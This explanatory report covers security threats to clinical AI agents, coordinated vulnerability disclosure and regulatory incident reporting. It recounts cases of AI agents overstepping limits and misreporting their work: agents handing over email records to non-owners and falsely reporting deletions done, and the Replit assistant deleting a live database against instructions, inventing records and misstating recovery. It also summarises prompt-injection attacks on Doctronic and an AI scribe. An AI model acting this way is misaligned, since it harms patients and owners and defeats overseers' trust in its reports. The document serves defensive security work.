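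The scenarios about groups of agents have the least research behind them. Baek and colleagues analysed 22 studies in which researchers had attacked agents and published code, data or other materials. Most of the attacks targeted a single agent's reasoning, memory or tools. Less of the work covered several agents together, people's trust in agents or effects that take a long time to appear. Baek and colleagues excluded studies without published materials, and those may fill some of these gaps.

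### A test of agents with real email accounts

Some of the clearest demonstrations of these threats come from a non-clinical laboratory study, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The study used six agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts and a shared chat server, and could run commands on their own virtual computers. Each had an owner who controlled it, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents, sometimes normally and sometimes trying to make them misbehave.

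*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an agent that disclosed 124 email records, including sensitive personal information, to someone who was not its owner and had no right to them. The agent had legitimate access to the mailbox, and the other person only had to make the request seem reasonable. A clinic receptionist is trained to check who is calling about a patient's test results. An agent needs an equivalent check, which should run in ordinary software because a language model may accept a plausible story as proof of identity.

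In another case, someone other than the owner asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting individual emails. After further requests, it reset the email program on its computer and lost access to its mail, without reliably confirming that the secret was gone.

In several cases, agents reported a task as complete when it was not. For example, an agent might report that it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. A clinical agent could similarly report that it had cancelled a prescription when the order was still active. Staff would need to check the order itself, not the agent's message, to know whether it was active.

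Some attempts to mislead the agents failed, and one agent refused to help fake the sender of an email. Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, so their results can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. They also gave the agents more freedom than the default settings allow and went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is to keep untrusted people from writing directly to an agent. A company can follow that advice with an agent that serves one employee, but a hospital can't if its agent's job is to answer patients, because it has no way to vet everyone who might write.

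### Nine agents at a health technology company

Maiti applied these findings to nine OpenClaw agents at a company whose subsidiaries supply clinical AI, documentation and patient engagement systems to large hospital networks. The agents do not seem to have treated patients. Maiti's design would let them reach outside services that are mainly for programming, project management and staff messaging.

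Maiti is vice-president of trust at Commure, a health technology company, and founder and chief executive of nFactor Technologies. These roles give Maiti unusual access to a fleet of working agents, but also an interest in presenting the threat as serious and the proposed defences as sound.

Maiti divides the risks into six domains and links each to the security requirements of HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

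| Domain | What can go wrong | HIPAA requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential exposure | Other programs or people can read the agent's passwords and keys | Access controls | Audit of the nine agents |
| Execution abuse | Someone gets the agent to run harmful commands | Access controls and management of access rights | Red-team study |
| Network egress | The agent can send data to any address | Security of data in transit | Red-team study |
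| Prompt integrity | The agent follows hostile text or accepts a false identity | Access controls and security training | Red-team study |
| Database access | The agent gives patient records to someone not entitled to them | Records of who used which data | Red-team study |
| Configuration drift | Agents end up with different software versions and protections | Regular security evaluation | Audit of the nine agents |

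In the red-team study, by Shapira and colleagues, the researchers played the attackers. Maiti rates prompt integrity as a high risk, configuration drift as a medium one and the other four as critical. Configuration drift concerns the agents' settings, unlike the drift in performance that affects clinical models.

Maiti argues, probably too broadly, that every weakness in the red-team study becomes a potential HIPAA violation once an agent works with systems that process patient data. An agent stuck in an endless loop wastes computing power, but it would not obviously break the law unless it also made patient records unavailable or exposed them. A more important problem for patients is that HIPAA protects health information, so a list organised around it does not naturally cover an agent that keeps every record confidential but orders the wrong drug.

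The company audited its agents on 11 March 2026, using another AI agent with access to all nine machines. The audit found four serious problems on three of them. One machine had 12 keys for outside services, including a code repository and the service that ran the language model, in a settings file that programs running on the machine could read. Two machines had configuration files containing credentials with overly broad read permissions, and a third had exposed another key to the model service. The other six machines had no findings above low severity.

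The company fixed all four problems the same day by removing the keys from the settings files and restricting access to the configuration files. It left four medium-severity findings open, all involving files that held credentials. Maiti reports no breach of patient data, so the audit found vulnerabilities in agents in use rather than an incident.

Removing an exposed key from a file does not make the key safe if somebody has already copied it. The company would have to replace the key and check the logs for unfamiliar use, and Maiti describes neither step. The fix also saved backups of the old settings files, which may still contain the keys.

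Maiti proposes four layers of protection:

- The agent runs in an isolated environment, which limits the damage a harmful command can do.
- A separate program holds the keys and makes requests on the agent's behalf, so that the agent never sees them.
- The network blocks connections to any address that is not on an approved list.
- The software labels each message with its verified sender and marks outside text as untrusted.

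Maiti considers the last layer the weakest because it works only if the language model follows instructions about which text to trust. The other three don't depend on the model's behavior, but they also have gaps. Some of the agents are allowed to contact the messaging services Slack and Telegram, so a misled agent might still send data out through them. A misled agent could also use the key-holding program for any request the program allows.

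The evidence that the design works is thin. Maiti describes a 90-day deployment, but the audit came only 36 days after the first version of the agents' machines. The full four-layer design was still a target at that point, so the audit results come from an earlier, partly protected system. Maiti claims in the abstract that the design covers all eleven attack patterns in the red-team study, but claims only nine in the main text, and those nine seem to include a case of helpful cooperation between agents that needed no defence. Maiti gives no results from repeating the attacks against the finished design. The most reliable lesson for a hospital is that even a company with a dedicated security team can leave important keys in readable files, as this one did, so it is worth asking any vendor of agents where it keeps its keys and who can read them.

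### Labelling three incidents

The Ontario notetaker, the Doctronic test and the upload at Johns Hopkins Bayview show how the OWASP categories work on real events.

Identity and Privilege Abuse fits the notetaker best, because the tool used access that should have ended when the doctor left the hospital. Goal Hijack does not fit, because recording meetings is the notetaker's intended function. The word "abuse" suggests deliberate misuse, but a hospital can cause the same event by forgetting to withdraw access.

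Security researchers manipulated Doctronic in a test. Agent Goal Hijack applies if the part they tested could take actions. If it could only answer questions, the prompt injection entry in the companion list is more accurate. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation would also apply if a clinician acted on the altered output.

None of the ten categories fits the Bayview upload, because an employee uploaded the file and the public AI platform only received it. The entry for sensitive information disclosure in the 2025 edition of the companion list comes closer, but it would apply more clearly if the platform later revealed the file to someone else.

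Many other clinical failures also fall outside the ten categories. The sepsis model that raised far more alerts during the pandemic was a risk score, not an agent. When an AI scribe omits an allergy, there may be no attacker involved and no tools to misuse. The companion list's misinformation entry could cover a false statement in the scribe's note, but an omission does not fit it well. A hospital that recorded only failures matching the ten categories would miss much of what has gone wrong in real care.

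Other events fit several categories at once. Suppose the inbox agent follows a forged letter, stores the false dose in its memory and uses its refill tool to request the drug. A doctor approves the request because the agent's summary looks thorough, and the pharmacy's agent then schedules three more deliveries. Goal Hijack, Memory and Context Poisoning, Tool Misuse, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation and Cascading Failures all apply to this one event. If five hospitals each reported the same event under a single category, they could choose five different ones. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories, according to Help Net Security.

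### What a label leaves out

The taxonomy that Baek and colleagues published in September 2026 allows for this overlap by giving each threat several labels. They reviewed 66 studies and describe a threat as *T* = ⟨*S*, *B*, *P*, *A*⟩:

- *S* is the set of affected parts, such as the agent's memory or its tools.
- *B* is the set of boundaries through which hostile information or authority enters or spreads, such as documents from outside.
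- *P* is the set of security properties that the threat violates, such as confidentiality or integrity.
- *A* is the set of designs, such as a single agent or a group, in which researchers have tested the attack.

A design missing from *A* may still be vulnerable, because *A* records only what researchers have tested. The description is more informative than a single category, but Baek and colleagues point out that it links these attributes "without encoding temporal order or causal sequences".

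Order matters because two events can have the same labels and need different repairs. Suppose two clinics each receive a forged letter, and in both events *S* is memory and tools, *B* is outside documents and *P* is integrity. At the first clinic, the letter puts a false dose in the agent's memory, and the agent uses it for a refill a month later. At the second, the letter makes the agent request the wrong refill immediately, and the agent then saves the wrong dose in its memory. Preventing letters from changing the memory would have stopped the wrong refill at the first clinic. At the second, it would have protected only later refills, because the first request had already gone to the pharmacy.

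To find other affected patients, the first clinic has to check everything the agent did with that memory during the month before the refill, while the second can start with a refill sent on the day the letter arrived.

Labels do not establish cause either. A reviewer might find hostile text in a letter and classify the event as Agent Goal Hijack, even though the agent had ignored the text and copied a mistyped dose from an old record. The hostile text would still be a vulnerability worth fixing, but removing it would not have changed the refill. To support the label, the reviewer would have to show that the agent read the letter before it chose the dose and that the letter affected the choice.

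Sotiropoulos and colleagues use a 2025 incident at the software company Replit as their example of Rogue Agents. A coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, made up thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could undo the deletion. No attacker was involved, though Help Net Security explains that an attacker would exploit the same permissions through prompt injection. The Rogue Agents label is correct, but it can draw attention to the assistant's strange behaviour and away from the permissions somebody had given it, without which it could not have deleted the database.

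## Disclosing a vulnerability to the maker and the public

When an outsider finds a weakness in a clinical AI system, usually only the maker can fix it, and the hospitals and patients who rely on the system do not know about it. Security researchers handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. US law requires the makers of many connected medical devices to plan for such reports, but it requires much less of companies that sell chatbots and AI scribes.

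### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in a letter can make a hospital's summarising tool leave out a diagnosis. Disclosing this would normally take five steps.

1. Private report. The researcher writes to the maker's security contact, explains what could happen to a patient and gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.
2. Acknowledgement. A person at the company confirms that the report has arrived. The security company Mindgard asks for this within seven days in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.
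3. Reproduction. The maker's engineers repeat the test. Under MDSec's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a maker that cannot reproduce the problem should ask for more information within 30 days. One that can should say whether it already knew and when it expects to have a fix.
4. Fix. The maker changes the product, and ideally the researcher tests it again.
5. Publication. The researcher or the maker describes the weakness, so that customers can check whether it affected them and other companies can look for it in their own products.

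The finder usually sets a deadline, because a maker that could keep a weakness secret indefinitely would have little reason to spend money on fixing it. Mindgard's policy gives the deadline as 90 days in one passage and 30 in another. Mindgard allows extensions for makers that show progress, and may warn people sooner if someone is already exploiting the weakness. If a maker doesn't reply after at least three contact attempts over 30 days or more, Mindgard may bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a US centre that passes vulnerability reports between finders and makers. In its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI reserves the right to inform such bodies, including the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, without the maker's consent.

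### What device makers must do

Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security duties for makers of "cyber devices", which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker might exploit. A company that applies to the FDA to sell one must submit a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure. It must also supply updates, on a regular cycle for known weaknesses and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

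Unlike the statute, the FDA's guidance is not binding. The agency reissued its guidance on these applications in February 2026 to match new quality-system rules. It recommends that the plan state who monitors for vulnerabilities, where they look, how quickly the company will produce patches and how it will tell customers. For devices already on sale, guidance from 2016 encourages makers to warn customers within 30 days of learning about a vulnerability that poses an unacceptable risk to patients, and to fix it within 60 days.

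The statute applies only when a company files an application, so it may not cover an older device until the maker changes the device enough to need a new review. It does not cover products that are not medical devices, which include most AI scribes and general chat tools. A scribe company that handles records for a US hospital still has to protect them under HIPAA, but HIPAA does not specify how the company should receive vulnerability reports from outsiders.

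### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic runs a public chatbot that answers health questions and refers patients to its own doctors. In Utah it also runs a restricted service that renews prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to waive particular state rules for a company while the office studies its product. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term for the pilot.

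The service may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In the first of three phases, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries.

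It is unclear whether federal device rules apply. The FDA said in January that the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the law unsettled at minimum, because a bill pending in Congress would expressly let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval.

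### The warning to Doctronic

In January 2026, testers at Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, got Doctronic's public chatbot to give unsafe medical advice and to put a wrong dose in a note meant for a doctor. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, Mindgard wrote to Doctronic's support team on 23 January and two days later received an automated message saying the issue was resolved. On 27 January it wrote again to say that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish. Two days later the ticket was closed again. Mindgard published on 4 March, 40 days after its first message, and said the flaws persisted.

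The process seems to have failed at the second step, since nothing in this sequence shows that anyone able to judge the report had read it. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Axios that the company takes security research seriously and welcomes responsible disclosure. A company that welcomes disclosure needs a security address that researchers can find and support staff who know where to forward misdirected reports. Mindgard could also have tried harder to reach a person. Its current policy, which may be newer than the case, favours a designated security contact and several methods of communication.

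The pilot agreement did little to help, because neither its cybersecurity clause nor its reporting clause mentions vulnerability reports from outsiders. The cybersecurity clause covers matters such as protecting against data leaks and checking that nobody has altered the software. The reporting clause requires Doctronic to tell the state about users' complaints and any harm it learns a renewal has caused.

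### What each side's evidence shows

Doctronic and the state replied that Mindgard had tested a different system from the one in the pilot. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Pavelle said that the pilot system gets a patient's list of drugs from existing records, can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed and checks doses against outside databases. Pavelle argued that someone might persuade a chatbot to write that it will prescribe a drug, but that the text does not authorise a prescription or change the service for other users. The altered dose was for an opioid, and Doctronic excludes opioids from all its programmes. A doctor reviews every prescription on the public service.

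Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that his company could neither confirm nor rule out that Doctronic ran a separate version of the chatbot. The researchers argued that weaknesses in the underlying system could still matter if the other safeguards failed.

Mindgard's test is good evidence of a vulnerability in the public chatbot. Mindgard profits from concern about AI security, but Doctronic did not deny that the chatbot had produced the text, calling this a known property of language models. But the test involved no patient and did not show that anyone could have obtained a wrong prescription through the pilot. The note with the wrong dose is more worrying than the bad advice, because a doctor who trusted the note might not ask the patient about the dose again.

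Doctronic's defence is also plausible. If ordinary software fixes the drug and the dose, no conversation can change either. However, the pilot system also asks patients about side effects and new illnesses, and someone who misled it could renew a drug that they should no longer take. Pavelle doubted that there was a large black market for statins, but the list also includes blood thinners. These can be dangerous for a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer, as Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, points out in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A patient who wants to avoid an appointment has a reason to mislead the system.

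The records the pilot relies on are also less complete than Pavelle's description suggests. In a memo on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) explained that a pharmacy dispensing record can show a prescription as active after a doctor has stopped the drug. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full medical record or book a free telehealth visit.

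The state reviewed Mindgard's report and concluded, according to its page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". That may well be true, but people who try to manipulate a chatbot are not typical users. Neither Doctronic nor the state responded with results from a similar attack on the pilot system, which would have been much stronger evidence than a description of its design. The agreement requires Doctronic to keep its test systems separate from its live ones, so Mindgard or another tester could have tried the attack on a test system with invented patients. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) calls the difference between the system Mindgard attacked and the pilot system reassuring but not conclusive, which seems right.

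### Doctors' objections and the pilot since July

Later criticism came mainly from doctors and concerned the plan to reduce their role. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. They asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day, because doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

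The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board on 25 June, urging it to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence supported them. It argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness, and that agreement between the AI and the reviewing doctors does not by itself prove the tool safe. The letter does not mention Mindgard's test, so it adds no evidence about security, but it is relevant to Doctronic's defence because review by a doctor is one of the pilot's main safeguards and the later phases would weaken that review.

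In the state's five-month results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the rest to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%, or about one in 15 of all requests. In the second phase, the AI could send such renewals to the pharmacy before a doctor had looked at them. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, adds that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that an independent evaluation had begun. These figures describe ordinary patients, so they do not measure how the system would respond to an attacker.

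In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The state has since published stricter terms in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Originally, the whole pilot could advance to the second phase after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 separately, and the state must still approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

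The pilot's first term ended in October 2026, and extending it required a state decision. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that Utah had kept the programme. That doesn't establish whether the state had formally extended the term or let any drugs into the second phase. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the state has approved three more pilots, including another refill service and an app that can issue first-time prescriptions for acne. New proposals will also have to pass technical vetting by outside evaluators, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If the evaluators test attacks on the same system that patients will use, the vetting could prevent another dispute like the one over Doctronic.

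### An unnamed AI scribe

An AI scribe case made public in July 2026 is harder to assess because the only account comes from HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. In *The Silent Global Breach* (2026), the company says a researcher noticed a doctor using a scribe during an appointment in autumn 2025. Within two hours, HiddenLayer's team found that importing a malicious document into a patient's record could expose the scribe company's passwords and two weeks of consultation transcripts. The product documented visits for more than two million patients a week, and its maker advertised compliance with HIPAA and several security standards.

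HiddenLayer gives no evidence that an attacker ever used the weakness, despite the title, so this is a vulnerability rather than a known breach. HiddenLayer also does not say whether it told the maker, how the maker responded or whether a fix exists. At least six months passed between discovery and publication, which would have been enough time to report the weakness privately and fix it.

Mindgard named Doctronic and gave dates, so Doctronic could dispute the finding in public and readers could compare the two accounts. HiddenLayer did not name the scribe, which makes sense if the weakness is still there, since naming it would direct attackers to millions of patients' records. But a clinic cannot tell from HiddenLayer's account whether it uses that scribe. The standards that HiddenLayer lists do not require testing with hostile documents, so the clinic can still ask its own supplier whether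 anyone has tested its product that way.

### Why these weaknesses are awkward to disclose

An attack on a language model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, which makes it hard to reproduce reliably. If an attack works one time in five, an engineer who tries it five times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report in good faith. The finder should therefore say how many attempts were made and how many succeeded. Even if 50 attempts all fail after a fix, the attack could still have a success rate of up to about 6%.

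A fix may also be partial, because most defences against prompt injection only make an attack harder. Mindgard may keep a case open if a slight rewording of the attack gets past the fix. Because retraining a model takes time, it will consider an extension if the maker protects users with temporary measures. A maker that announces a fix should say what kind it is, because a hospital may want to keep its own precautions if the maker has only added a filter.

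A hospital that uses ordinary software can learn from a security notice that version 4.1 is vulnerable and version 4.2 is safe. An online chatbot may have no version number that its users can see, and its maker can change the instructions, filters or model overnight. A researcher who repeats a January test in March may therefore be testing a different system. In the Doctronic dispute, outsiders could not tell how much the public chatbot and the pilot system had in common. A dated public list of changes to each would have helped.

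Someone who finds a weakness may not even know whom to tell, because a scribe company may rent its language model from one supplier and get its document software from another. The danger may come from the combination, as it did in HiddenLayer's account. MDSec expects a maker to name any other products that a weakness affects, which could include much of the industry if the weakness is common to most language models.

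Publishing a flaw in a chatbot can help attackers more than publishing one in ordinary software, which often takes technical skill to exploit. An attack on a chatbot may be a paragraph that anyone can copy, and it may work on other products too. However, Mindgard's chief product officer, Aaron Portnoy, told Axios that such systems were among the easiest targets of Portnoy's career, so a determined attacker would have had little need for the report. A sensible compromise is to publish the kind of weakness, its consequences, the dates and the success rate, but give the text of the attack only to the maker and a coordinator until the flaw is fixed. The coordinator would have to confirm the finding, because other researchers could not check it without the text.

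## Reporting incidents to regulators and patients

Coordinated disclosure deals with weaknesses that may never have hurt anyone. If a patient is harmed or patient data leaks, the law may also require a report. The reporting rules for patient harm mostly cover only products classed as medical devices, so a serious error by an AI scribe can go unreported without anyone breaking the law.

### Who has to report what

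| Route | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device reports | Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
| US device reports | Hospital, nursing home or outpatient centre, but not a physician's office | Death or serious injury | Deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, injuries to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
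| US health data breaches | Hospital or other provider | Exposure of unsecured patient data | Patients and the health department (HHS), plus the media if more than 500 residents of a state are affected | 60 days from discovery, but yearly to HHS for breaches affecting fewer than 500 people |
| US health data breaches | Vendor | The same | The hospital or other provider | 60 days from discovery |
| UK Yellow Card scheme | Staff and patients | An event that caused or almost caused an injury, or wrong or delayed care | The device regulator (MHRA) | As soon as possible |
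| UK manufacturer duties | Manufacturer | Serious incident | MHRA | 2 days for a serious public health threat, 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in health, 15 for the rest |
| EU device vigilance | Manufacturer | Serious incident | National authority | 2, 10 or 15 days, on the same pattern |
| EU AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply | Provider (usually the developer) of a high-risk system | Serious incident, but for medical devices only a breach of fundamental-rights law | National authority | Usually 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and some widespread incidents |

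US hospitals do not have to report a malfunction that has not yet killed or seriously injured anyone. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, they may report it voluntarily through MedWatch, the agency's public reporting programme. The manufacturer must report such a malfunction within 30 days of learning of it. Under the regulation in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, that period starts when the company receives information "from any source", and the company must also investigate the cause.

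In Britain, a serious incident is one that led, or might have led, to death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious public health threat. MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* includes indirect harm, such as a delayed diagnosis. This matters because software rarely acts on a patient directly. MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* gives examples including an AI tool that misses signs of a stroke on a brain scan and a security weakness that silences a patient monitor's alarms. A manufacturer must also report a user's mistake if poor design or unclear instructions contributed to it.

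In the US, HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* treats an improper disclosure of patient data as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The organisation has to consider what the data was, who received it, whether they viewed it and how far the risk has since been reduced. An exception applies if the organisation believes in good faith that the recipient could not have kept the information. A hospital would struggle to use that exception after an employee attached a spreadsheet of patient data to a public chatbot, because the company behind the chatbot can store files.

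A vendor has up to 60 days to report a breach to the hospital. The hospital's own 60 days to notify patients may start only then, so patients may wait up to 120 days for a letter. Xsolis took more than 120 days to report to HHS.

The EU deadlines for devices come from Article 87 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation. Article 73 of the AI Act adds a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. It has little practical effect yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, makers of medical devices will report injuries under the device rules. They will report under the AI Act only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination.

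### Following one missing allergy

Suppose a woman tells her doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell shut. An AI scribe leaves this out of the draft note, and the doctor signs it. A week later a colleague checks the note, sees no allergy listed and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The woman has a severe allergic reaction and recovers after emergency treatment.

If this happens in an American physician's office, probably nobody has to tell a regulator, because the office is exempt from the reporting duties that apply to hospitals and the scribe may not be a medical device. In a hospital clinic, the hospital would have 10 working days to tell the manufacturer, and the manufacturer would then have 30 days to tell the FDA, but only if the scribe counted as a device. The data breach rules would not require a report either, because the note was wrong but nobody disclosed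 it improperly. The emergency department might report a reaction to amoxicillin, but without any mention of the scribe.

In England, the event is more likely to reach the regulator. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* quotes NHS England guidance that a product which only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but one which uses generative AI to summarise probably is. This scribe wrote a summary, so its supplier would probably have to report the event, within 10 days if the supplier's risk analysis had not anticipated the problem and within 15 if it had. But the supplier first has to hear about the reaction. NHS's *Reporting safety issues about medical devices to the MHRA* asks NHS organisations to notify the developer as well as the regulator. Professionals in Scotland and Northern Ireland use separate reporting systems, according to MHRA's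 *Software and artificial intelligence (AI) as a medical device*.

Elsewhere in Europe, the supplier would report the omission to a national authority if the scribe were a medical device. It would not also have to report it under the AI Act unless, for example, the scribe omitted allergies more often for patients with foreign accents and this amounted to unlawful discrimination. A scribe that is not a medical device would probably not be a high-risk system either, so neither EU medical device law nor the AI Act would require a report.

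If the doctor notices the omission and adds the allergy before signing, an American hospital has no duty to report the near miss. The MHRA expects manufacturers to report a problem that could have caused serious harm even if a user caught it in time, and it has urged GPs to report all suspected inaccuracies in AI tools. In a comment under the Pulse article, a GP named Dylan Summers asked why AI should be treated differently from doctors, who do not report themselves for slips they correct in their own first drafts.

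One answer is that the same scribe may make the same mistake in thousands of other clinics, where not every doctor will notice. But Summers has a point, because MedStar's evaluations found several errors in each encounter. If GPs reported every one, the regulator would have trouble finding serious errors, such as missing allergies, among minor ones, such as misspelt street names. It would be more practical to ask GPs to report any error that could have caused serious harm if they had missed it, and any smaller error that keeps recurring.

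### What the databases miss

Reports that reach a regulator may still be of little use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, to a set of 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. The reports dated from 2010 to 2023, and two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with an app, accounted for 594 of them (63%).

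Babic and colleagues report an even higher concentration, with fewer than five devices accounting for more than 98% of reports. This does not fit their own breakdown, in which the four largest product categories account for 776 reports, or 82%. By either figure, the database contains almost nothing about most AI devices. Those devices could work well, few hospitals could be using them, or nobody could be reporting their faults. The two products with the most reports may rank highest because their makers are unusually careful about reporting.

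Many of the reports also lack basic facts, and more often than reports about medical devices in general.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the person reporting was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Occupation of the person reporting | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure may be too high, since the counts in the paper come to 65%. A missing date is a serious problem for AI, because an investigator cannot tell which version of the software was running. A missing location makes it hard to check whether a model does worse at one kind of hospital.

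The labels can also be misleading. The database classified two of the 943 events as deaths, but in both cases the family who reported the death did not attribute it to the glucose meter. Conversely, a remote monitoring system had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Some failures are never reported because no single case looks like a malfunction. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, the model is badly wrong, but a doctor who saw only one of those patients would have had no reason to report it. Drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as patients or medical practices change, can go unreported for the same reason,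 as can a tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it.

Researchers also have trouble finding the AI devices. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases as they stood in May 2025. Most did not mark which devices used AI, mainly because the standard naming systems for devices have no term for it. Britain's public register did not give device names. Approvals, adverse events and recalls were usually in separate databases, which sometimes used different names for the same product. The EU was building a shared database but had not yet opened its adverse-event section.

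Ong and colleagues compare the result to driving in thick fog, where one can see enough to avoid a truck but not smaller obstacles. One of them, Hugh Harvey, founded Hardian Health, which is developing a commercial tool for searching these databases and could profit from the problem. The problem is still real, as two analyses of the same FDA database show. The analysis of 266 reports cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin was dominated by a mammography machine that is not among the leading products in Babic and colleagues' data. The two analyses covered different years and each used its own list of AI devices, so their results were quite different.

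Reports often arrive late, too. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of FDA reports on all kinds of devices. Manufacturers filed more than 1.2 million reports after the legal deadline, over 400,000 of them more than six months after learning of the event. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a later study of summary reports, which cover several events in one filing. Of these, 55% missed the 30-day limit, and form errors left 11,902 events out of the count. Most events in the summary reports involved high-risk devices, so the figures may not hold for AI software.

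The FDA is replacing MAUDE with a system called AEMS, which covers all the products the agency regulates and publishes reports in near real time. The FDA launched AEMS in March 2026 and planned to add medical devices by the end of May. In July, the FDA's *MDR Data Files* still listed that move as due during 2026. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects AEMS to make device reports easier to sort and chart, and to include reports back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covers only ten years (*Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026). The duty to report has not changed. Faster publication will help people notice clusters of events sooner, but reports will still lack any date or software version that nobody entered.

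### Why a count is not a rate

FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using reports to calculate how often a device fails or to compare devices. The database doesn't show how many times people used a device or what share of its problems they reported.

Suppose scribe A has 40 reports of serious errors and scribe B has 10. A looks worse, but doctors used A in 2 million consultations and B in 100,000. That gives 20 reports per million consultations for A and 100 for B, so B now looks five times worse. But if A's users report one serious error in ten and B's users report one in two, the true numbers are 400 errors for A and 20 for B, or 200 per million consultations for each. The reports alone could have led a reviewer to conclude that A was less safe or that B was, when both have the same rate of serious errors.

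The number of Yellow Card reports about AI scribes is hard to interpret for the same reason. When Pulse asked in 2025, the MHRA searched its database and found none. HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health service managers, found five in the 12 months to the start of May 2026. They concerned wrong information in the output, errors in saving files, and patients' consent to the product's use.

Experts told HSJ they would have expected more reports, given how widely general practices already use scribes. MedStar's findings suggest the same. Even if only one draft in 100,000 contained a dangerous error, a product used for a million visits would produce ten such errors. The five reports are therefore good evidence that the reporting system is not working well, but they are almost no help in judging how safe the scribes are.

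### Why staff do not report

The most basic reason is that staff may not know AI was involved. In the allergy case, the colleague who prescribed amoxicillin saw an ordinary signed note, so if she reported the incident, she would probably describe it as a documentation error. Raj Ratwani of MedStar said at the event covered by Healthcare Innovation that front-line staff often attribute such problems to something else. At the same event, Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke Health's AI evaluation and governance programme, said many health systems have no consistent way to link a safety event to a particular AI system.

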